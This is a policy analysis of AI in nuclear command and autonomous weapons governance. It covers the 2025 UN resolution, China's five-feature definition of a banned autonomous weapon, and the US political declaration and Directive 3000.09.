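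Ford accepts the danger but thinks that AI could improve on the present system. An American president would have only a few minutes to respond to an attack warning, and Ford's impression is that the set of prepared strike plans is quite limited. Planners might not have time to work out a new option if the president wanted to spare some targets and add others. An AI tool could draft one and estimate the civilian deaths it would cause. The president might still decide less well than he would with hours and a room full of advisers, but he would have neither in a real attack. Ford's comparison is fair, though it assumes that the tool works well in a crisis unlike any it has been used in before. His argument also concerns only the choice of response, so it does not address the risk that the warning is false.

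Vaddi makes a similar case for early warning, where faster detection could give a president more time. So governments have a reason to resist limits on warning and decision support that does not apply to launch itself. However, the Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues on some, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

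### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

In October 2025 Mexico asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee to adopt the first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The committee did so on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, the six nuclear powers that had opposed it in committee voted against it again, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

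The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is close to the nuclear powers' own pledges and cites several of them. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged the nuclear powers to publish doctrines confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to tell other states how they put this into effect, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

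Supporting this non-binding text would have committed governments to little. Mexico's delegate stressed that it had no budget and created no new process, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, Britain and the United States jointly objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their 2022 pledge almost word for word. The objection has some basis in the text, which mentions benefits for verifying disarmament but none for early warning or for a president with little time to decide. Governments with no nuclear weapons raised it too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could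 have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

The difference in scope probably mattered as well, although the three governments did not mention it. Their pledge covers actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, while the resolution covers the whole command system, and governments disagree on what that includes. Su and colleagues found that the American definition of NC3 includes everything from monitoring threats to managing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. A government that voted yes would have accepted a broad standard in words it had not chosen, and invited questions about systems it keeps secret.

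The United States had a further reason to be wary, which was its hostility to UN oversight of AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation opposed a general resolution on military AI, which the committee also adopted, as a step towards "a global governance regime". The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier. Britain and France, by contrast, objected to the nuclear text in particular. When the full Assembly adopted the general resolution by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations listed neither country among the opponents or the five abstainers.

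Russia may have had a different concern. In an earlier comment on military AI, it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. The same objection would apply to a demand for "human control and oversight". China had already accepted the narrow principle with Biden, so its abstention suggests that it was unwilling to go further, at least in a UN text.

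Egypt voted in favour, but its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to find common ground.

The resolution also placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. Outside the Assembly, the nuclear powers have remained reluctant to make commitments. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine of those states had boycotted the parties' conference. Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on AI in nuclear systems when they met in September 2026. American officials reported an understanding on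 military AI after the Shenzhen summit in November, but it was not in writing.

### Whether the pledges change anything

Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because neither president was likely to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He argues that if leaders would refuse to hand any decision to a computer, it would be this one.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states obey most treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do.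 Deep agreements give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that deep ones would hold.

In the two-state model, a limit is shallow when n, a state's own net risk from going ahead, is so high that the state would hold back whatever its rival did. McGuire's story about the puzzled Pentagon staff suggests that this was true of the United States in 2021. He still thinks it is, arguing that removing people from the launch decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. The UN vote also fits the objection, because the powers that had promised human control in their own words refused a text that went somewhat further.

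But the Soviet Union did find automation attractive, as Ford himself points out. It built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Ford says was apparently designed to launch the remaining Soviet arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. As far as he knows, Russia still keeps it in service.

McGuire attributes the difference to the two countries' circumstances. He says Russia automated because it had less trust that its people would carry out a launch order, not because it feared that the Americans were ahead in automation. It was particularly doubtful that they would do so after a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the leaders before they can respond. The United States is more confident that its officers would obey and has planned extensively for such a strike. In the model, an automatic system gave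 Moscow a benefit that did not depend on what Washington built, which lowered Russia's n but not America's.

Perimeter therefore weakens the claim that no leader would ever delegate a launch, but it does not show that the pledges restrain anyone. If Ford is right that the system is still running, Russia did not have to switch it off to declare in 2026 that people play a decisive role.

The pledges might matter more to later leaders. A government can make a promise that requires no sacrifice at the time, and its successors may find it awkward to break when automation has become more tempting. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, for example, a government could come to see automatic retaliation as a way to protect its deterrent. McGuire wants human control over the launch decision to remain one of the few clear lines in military AI, and thinks a ban on fully autonomous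 nuclear weapons could be another. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese commitment "a valuable first step".

Some evidence suggests that the American pledge has become established. Congress wrote a version into law, and the Trump administration repeated the pledge's wording in May 2026 despite its hostility to international rules on AI. However, the pledge may have survived because keeping it still requires little sacrifice. Stronger evidence would be a leader who wanted to automate launch decisions but held back because of the pledge, and no such case is known. The law's wording is also fairly weak, since it states a policy about what AI "should not compromise" and does not prohibit any particular system.

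### Automation once nuclear war has begun

Ford also argues that full automation might make sense in one extreme situation, after all-out nuclear war has begun. A government might then try to destroy as many of the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as possible before they could be launched, which strategists call damage limitation. Ford believes machines will be poor at deterrence and at managing escalation for the foreseeable future, because both depend on the fears, values and ambitions of each side's leaders. He thinks these matter much less when the task is to find and destroy weapons quickly.

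Ford compares this to a warship's close-in weapon system, a last line of defence that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. A crew far from civilians and under heavy attack may reasonably switch it to automatic. He concedes that automated nuclear warfighting would hardly be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, but doubts that leaders would care much about consistency "if the world were already burning".

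McGuire and Vaddi hold similar positions. McGuire insists that a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that AI might make many later decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president approving one overall plan, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike their targets without separate approval. He says that no American nuclear delivery system can do this now, but that people may see benefits in it in 30 years.

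The comparison with the warship has a weakness. A crew can usually tell when missiles are approaching, and a mistake would waste ammunition or, at worst, destroy one aircraft. Before switching a nuclear force to automatic, someone would have to establish that all-out war had begun, possibly with failing sensors and communications. If that judgement were wrong, the system would start the war whose damage it was meant to limit. The option could also be dangerous in peacetime, because a rival that knew about it might fear a sudden automated attack and put its own missiles on higher alert.

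The pledges do not clearly rule out such a system, because "the decision to use nuclear weapons" could mean the first launch or every launch. The American law goes further by requiring human action when the armed forces carry out a president's order, but it may not require a separate action for each weapon.

American strategy may also be moving away from the situation Ford has in mind. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's nuclear strategy review, wants to give damage limitation less weight without abandoning it, and wants more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. Those weapons would require more decisions on the battlefield, which is where Vaddi expects the hardest choices between human authority and the speed of AI.

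## China's five-part definition of a banned autonomous weapon

China has supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons since 2016, though with some wavering, while the United States and Russia have resisted one. But the ban China describes would apply only to weapons that have all five features in its definition, and critics doubt that any military would want such a weapon.

### From a general protocol to a narrow ban

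In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not judge whether an attack was proportionate. It also expected them to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. China argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems, because the reviews vary from state to state and their findings are not binding.

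China had not yet said which weapons it meant. It wanted governments to agree on a definition first, and it dismissed "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners favour, as too vague to help.

In April 2018 China proposed a definition with five features in a new paper. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the paper no longer supported a protocol and referred only to the "applicability of general legal norms". A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation in Geneva did call for a protocol, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked what this covered. According to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the delegation replied that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or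 production. That same day, Kania writes, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

China added a condition for all military AI in *Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Weapons had to stay under human control, and states had to try to ensure that people could suspend them "at any time". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) combined this condition with the five features. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

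### The five features

| Feature | Definition in the 2022 paper | A weapon or system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | An unarmed scout drone |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | A drone whose pilot approves each attack |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation" | A missile that its crew can order to self-destruct |
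| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | A munition that attacks only radar stations |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations" | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

China's definition is much narrower than the usual one. A weapon that chose and attacked its own targets would still fall outside the ban if it had an off switch.

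Three short paragraphs of the 2022 paper determine how much the ban would cover. Paragraph 11 introduces the features of an unacceptable weapon with the words "should include but not limited to". If the five features were only examples, this phrase would widen the ban, since a weapon could also be banned for some other dangerous feature. If they are requirements, the phrase could narrow the ban, because each added requirement would exclude more weapons.

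In paragraph 12, China proposes a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It proposes no prohibition on weapons that lack one or more of the five, though the paragraph does not describe them as harmless. Even for weapons with all five, paragraph 12 says only that the international community "could consider" following the example of the blinding-laser protocol.

Under paragraph 13, acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they comply with humanitarian law and are always under human control, which means that people can use them reliably and suspend them at any time. China does not require a person to approve each attack, so a human "on the loop" would be enough. Paragraph 14 leaves each country to choose its own measures for regulating these weapons.

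The two categories do not cover every weapon. A weapon that nobody can stop but that reliably attacks only tanks falls outside the ban, which applies only to weapons that kill indiscriminately. It does not fit the other category either, because people must be able to suspend those weapons at any time. China's paper does not explain what states should do about such a weapon, although an enemy can create the problem by jamming a radio link.

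### Three weapons under the test

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023) cite loitering munitions as an example of systems that could qualify as autonomous weapons and that armies have reportedly used. Consider three hypothetical weapons that attack only military vehicles. The first is a loitering munition that can recognise and attack armoured vehicles without asking anyone, but that its operator can call back. The second is the same munition after it loses its radio link. The third is another army's drone swarm, which changes its tactics as it learns but obeys an order to abort.

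| Feature | Munition with a working recall | Same munition after losing its link | Learning swarm with an abort command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Arguable | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes, if the learning surprises its makers |
| Within China's ban? | No | No | No |
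| "Acceptable" to China? | Yes, if its use is lawful | Doubtful | Yes, if it is reliable and its use is lawful |

The first munition's recall command, ability to pick out vehicles and fixed software would each be enough to keep it out of the ban.

Whether the munition has the autonomy feature depends on when its task begins. If the task begins when an officer chooses the search area and launches the munition, a person has taken part, and almost no weapon could lack human intervention for the "entire process". If it begins after launch, a munition that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself has the feature, unless the operator's power to recall it counts as control.

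Once the link fails, the operator can no longer recall the munition. China could still argue that the weapon can be terminated, because its designers built in a recall command. Someone judging by the munition's state in flight would say that it cannot. The ban would not apply on either reading, because the munition still distinguishes between targets and its software does not learn.

The disconnected munition is much harder to call acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. A designer could solve this by making it land or destroy itself when it loses contact, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records the view that communication links must continue, "even if intermittent", so that people can take the ultimate decisions on lethal force. China's 2022 paper does not address lost links, although it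 lists less dependence on "human and external resources" among the main purposes of autonomy.

The learning swarm's abort command and its ability to recognise vehicles each keep it out of the ban. Even if its sensors were so poor that it attacked anything that moved, the abort command alone would exempt it from China's proposed prohibition. Such a swarm would still fail China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, and its use would violate the existing law against indiscriminate attacks. It's also unclear when learning would exceed "human expectations", because engineers who build a weapon to learn expect it to change. China itself asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

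### The criticism that the ban is nearly empty

Kania made the main objection in the week China announced its position. She argued that a ban on weapons with these features could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize all other autonomous weapons. The ban would not cover a weapon that had even limited human involvement or a failsafe for malfunctions.

She developed the point in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), written for the Brookings Institution. She wrote that no military seems interested in a weapon its operators can never stop. A weapon that kills indiscriminately would violate humanitarian law anyway. One that keeps learning during battle would give the enemy a chance to manipulate what it learns. An army has a practical reason to avoid each of these features even if it doesn't care about the law.

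The Chinese military also uses a much broader definition internally. Since 2011, its official dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon doesn't have to learn or be impossible to stop, and it must be able to distinguish targets, so it would normally fall outside the ban.

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, agree that China promotes a narrow understanding of these weapons while repeatedly supporting a legal ban on them. But the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not think the definition was narrow. The delegates expected rapid progress to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States, according to a passage reproduced in the online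 commentary *China's position on autonomous weapons*. That expectation could explain why China would want to ban weapons nobody has built, but not why the ban should cover a weapon without human oversight only if it also kills indiscriminately.

Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), finds the definition unchanged in China's contributions through 2025 and calls its cumulative test a "remarkably narrow line". He notes that a weapon could fall outside the ban and still be unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers in a crowded place. China has meanwhile become more cautious about the timing of a binding instrument. In 2024 it said it would support one "when conditions are ripe", which Mako explains meant after governments had agreed on definitions and scope. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW parties that November,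 called for balancing military needs with humanitarian concerns, and neither repeated nor revised the five features.

The text of the definition strongly supports the critics' case. A weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks anyone endangers its owner's troops, so its n in the two-state model would be very high. A state would refrain from building it whatever its rival did, so the ban would be what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call shallow. A swarm that obeys its commander has a much lower n, and China's definition doesn't cover it.

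### China's reasons and the blinding-laser precedent

China gives several reasons for a narrow ban. In 2022 it warned that broader discussions would raise more concerns and disagreements, making any result harder to reach. Autonomous weapons rely on technology that also has civilian uses, and China argued that general prohibitions might interfere with countries' rights to use it peacefully. In 2018 it had opposed any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology" (quoted by Kania).

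This is a good argument against banning research, because the software that steers a delivery drone can also steer a bomb. It is a weaker argument for narrowing a ban on use, because requiring a person to approve every attack would not affect delivery companies or farmers. China's proposal already covers only use, so China could accept a wider ban on use without giving up any civilian technology.

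China's argument from legitimate defence is more convincing. It points out that autonomy at some steps of an attack, such as detecting a target or steering, need not cause indiscriminate harm. A ban on all autonomy could therefore take away useful and lawful defences, such as gun systems that shoot down incoming missiles and have to react faster than a person can. But states could exempt these systems. China's paper recommends distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. A ban that made those distinctions could allow missile defences and still cover a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers.

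The protocol on blinding lasers gives China a precedent for a narrow ban agreed in advance. It still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even though such a laser might blind someone by accident. It also does not ban development, which is close to the position the Chinese delegation described to campaigners in 2018.

The comparison gives less support to China's definition of the weapon. The laser protocol bans weapons based mainly on what they are designed to do. A laser designed to blind people permanently is illegal to use even if its operator can switch it off and aims it only at enemy soldiers. If states had applied a test like China's, requiring that the laser also be unstoppable and indiscriminate, the protocol would have banned almost nothing. China's precedent therefore supports banning a small class of weapons early, but not requiring a weapon to meet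 five conditions at once.

### What China is building

The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, expects high-tech autonomous systems to be part of future wars. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report also found that China continued to invest in AI for uncrewed systems and decision support in 2024. FlightGlobal reported that a state-owned company displayed the Jetank, a large drone that can release dozens of small ones, at the Zhuhai air show that November.

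The clearest recent example is Atlas, a drone swarm system that the state-owned electronics company CETC demonstrated in March 2026. Mako describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). One operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones, whose software could reportedly tell targets apart, divide up tasks and carry out precision strikes. A single person could hardly make a considered judgement about each of 96 drones in a fast attack, but could presumably order all of them to stop, which would be decisive under China's test.

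*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, summarises an article in which CETC's research institute listed "autonomous learning and evolution" among five core capabilities of an effective swarm. The institute said that Chinese swarms had progressed from fixed programming to adapting through experience, but that fully autonomous learning during operations was still the "next frontier". It also said that swarms of identical drones could already recover by themselves from lost communications. China's arms industry thus has goals close to two of the conditions that the country's diplomats associate with unacceptable weapons, operation beyond human reach and learning, though CETC did not say that its drones would be impossible to stop.

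Other Chinese systems are less autonomous or less well understood. The GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, has reached operational testing and may accompany crewed aircraft. Mako finds that the armed drones China exports, such as the Wing Loong II and CH-4, are mainly piloted remotely, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. China publishes little about its legal reviews of weapons. Kania observed in 2020 that outsiders cannot tell how autonomous a drone is from its appearance, and the most impressive claims about Atlas come from state media and its manufacturer. The sources show that China is pursuing autonomous attack, but not how well its weapons would choose targets in battle.

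Chinese military writing supports the same conclusion. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications from January 2024 to July 2025. Senior officers repeatedly discussed making parts of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, more autonomous. Contributors paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. That would be surprising if fear of uncontrollable weapons drives China's proposal, though Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does in practice.

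The PLA's own newspaper, however, has published more articles asserting that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 such articles in *PLA Daily* in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while articles about AI in general increased 2.6-fold. Lim treats the figures as evidence of the institution's commitments, not of officers' private beliefs, because the newspaper prints nothing without official permission.

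War may make that commitment harder to keep. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily* now think drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. They cite Delta, a Ukrainian system, as an example to study. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers in the field make more decisions. If it doesn't, commanders could gain speed by letting machines do more within limits set from above.

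### Why China drew the line there

The simplest explanation is that China wanted a ban that would leave its own programmes untouched. Both the cumulative test and the limit to use have this effect. The timing of the air force's 2018 swarm contest offers some support, but armed forces and diplomats often act without coordinating. Protecting its programmes also does not fully explain China's position, because it could have done so by opposing new law, as Russia and the United States did in 2018. It must have seen some further advantage in supporting a ban.

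One possible advantage for China is pressure on the United States. Kania suggested that China might aim to influence democracies whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. She connected this with "legal warfare", the PLA's idea of using law to restrict and discredit an adversary. China did improve its reputation while giving up little. After China's 2018 statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added it to a list of 26 countries that supported a ban, while the United States remained among the five that explicitly rejected negotiating new law. But the proposal would barely constrain the American military legally, because it has no apparent interest in a weapon with all five features. If China had mainly wanted to hold back American drones, it would have asked for a ban that covered them.

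China may instead have asked only for what it thought every major power could accept. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single military power could block a broad ban, and China cited the difficulty of getting "any outcome" as a reason to keep the discussion narrow. A small first agreement might lead to more. But France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected new law in 2018 even though China had just offered its narrow definition. Because China insists on agreeing definitions first, it also has a reason to postpone any treaty for as long as governments disagree.

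China's concern for control may also be sincere. Kania thought it unlikely that the PLA would release fully autonomous "killer robots", because its command culture is centralised and its commanders distrust even human subordinates who act independently. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied official, military and academic writing in China and also found that the primacy of Party-led human control was a defining principle, along with a strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security. Because the Party worries about generals disobeying it, it has good reason to fear weapons that might do the same, but less reason to worry about a swarm that kills efficiently on its orders.

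These motives are compatible, and different parts of the government may hold different ones. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. The evidence best fits a government that wants uncontrollable weapons banned but cares more about staying free to build controllable ones. The evidence is weakest that China aims to constrain American forces through law, because the text would constrain them so little.

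If China changed its definition to propose banning any lethal autonomous weapon that people cannot stop, whether or not the weapon learns or kills indiscriminately, that would help show how much it values control for its own sake. China already says that acceptable weapons must allow suspension at any time, but the change might force the PLA to give up munitions that keep searching for targets after an enemy has jammed their links.

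## The US political declaration on military AI

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the US State Department published a political declaration on how armed forces should use AI. It revised the text that November, and 54 states had endorsed it by the following March. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers many military uses of AI besides weapons.

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks reproduce the November text and comment on each measure. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They say "military AI capabilities" include weapons, software that advises commanders, and even payroll and recruitment systems.

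### The ten measures

Under Measure A, a state's armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice. Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI in line with international law, and should consider how AI might help protect civilians. A legal review examines whether armed forces could lawfully use a new weapon. Steene and Jenks treat it as one option, alongside training and procedures for reporting violations.

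Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". Under measure D, states should minimise unintended bias. The measure covers only unintended bias because an army might deliberately build promotion software that favours, for example, air defence officers. Measure E requires "appropriate care" from the people who develop, deploy and use military AI.

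Under measure F, a military's own specialists should be able to audit how developers built a system. Steene and Jenks stress that this does not extend to outsiders. Under measure G, anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained to understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements and resist automation bias.

Under measures H and I, a system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and the military should test it rigorously within those uses throughout its service life. If the system keeps learning, the state should make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. China's 2022 paper lists learning beyond human expectations among the features of a weapon that states should ban, while the declaration only calls for monitoring it.

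Under Measure J, states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The response need not come from a person. Steene and Jenks mention self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than human controllers can.

Endorsing states also say they will implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and keep talking to one another.

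The declaration does not ban any weapon or limit how capable military systems may become. It provides for no inspectors or complaints procedure. A state could endorse it and still build a swarm that chooses human targets by itself, as long as it tested the swarm, trained the operators and complied with humanitarian law. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides what that means. Some flexibility makes sense in a text that covers both payroll software and missiles, but it means outsiders could seldom show that a state had broken its commitments.

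### From twelve measures to ten

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve measures in the February version. The State Department later removed the measure on nuclear weapons, moved the one on further talks to the list of commitments, and reworded most of the rest.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on their use | No clause |
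| Human judgement | Care "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" only |
| Switching a system off | States should "design and engineer" systems with the ability to disengage or deactivate them | Disengaging is one example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
| Audits | "Auditable methodologies", with no auditor named | Transparent to and auditable by "their relevant defense personnel" |
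| Exports | Talks should cover how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | No mention |
| Civilians | No separate measure | States should consider using AI to improve their protection |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

The last two changes strengthened the text, but most of the others gave governments more discretion. For autonomous weapons, the change to measure J probably matters most. Under the February version, every military AI system was supposed to have some means of shutting it down, but the November version let a state choose a different safeguard.

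The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had called the nuclear clause "a cardinal proposal". Some later works overlook its removal. For example, the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2025) lists the declaration among statements on AI and nuclear weapons, which is accurate only for the February version.

The State Department gave no reason for dropping the clause when it announced the new text, and Steene and Jenks do not mention the change. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) confirms that the original text included "nuclear norms" and urges the United States to "push for consensus" on them. The call for consensus suggests that some governments would not accept the clause, but CNAS names none. Britain and France are unlikely to have objected to the substance, since they had made the same pledge with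 the United States in 2022. The State Department may have wanted a text that non-nuclear states could endorse without taking a position on nuclear weapons, though this is a guess. The United States kept the principle in its own later statements.

### Who endorsed it

No other state publicly signed the February draft, according to CNAS. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Twelve days later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service the following week, gave a total of 47. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gave a total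 of 54 in March 2024, and no later total seems to be public.

Neither China nor Russia is on the official list of November 2023. The conflicting accounts of China's position probably come from confusion with the "Call to Action" on responsible military AI, which China endorsed at the same summit in The Hague. The Dutch and South Korean hosts had sponsored that document. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that 57 governments agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

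More than half of the states that endorsed the declaration are European, but Libya, Malawi and Singapore also endorsed it. At their first plenary meeting, in March 2024, the endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

### Directive 3000.09

Most of the declaration came from American domestic policy. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which called for auditable methods, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February declaration repeated much of this wording. The State Department softened the text in November, and as a result the United States promised less in the declaration than the Pentagon required of itself.

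The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, applies the principles to weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it three weeks before the Hague summit. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack.

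The directive is more specific than the declaration. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from its operator. A loitering munition that lost its radio link, the case China's paper leaves open, could therefore still attack, but only within those limits.

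An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles heading for a base or a crewed ship. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

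Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The Pentagon adopted the directive without waiting for a rival to do the same, which suggests it saw its own reasons for caution. Gallego (2026), a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, describes some of them. A badly tested weapon might kill American troops or civilians in a country that hosts American bases, and the host might then restrict access. Gallego adds that an adversary could deliberately provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. In the two-state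 model, skipping the tests has a high n. But the directive is an internal order, and the defence secretary can rewrite it without asking any other country.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update will weaken the safeguards.

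The memorandum requires the armed forces to test AI and keep it reliable and controllable, much as the declaration does. But it also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and commits the United States to a unilateral lead, which it describes as "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

The Pentagon has described its current policy as stricter than its text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement and sets out a procedure for authorising weapons that attack without an operator's approval.

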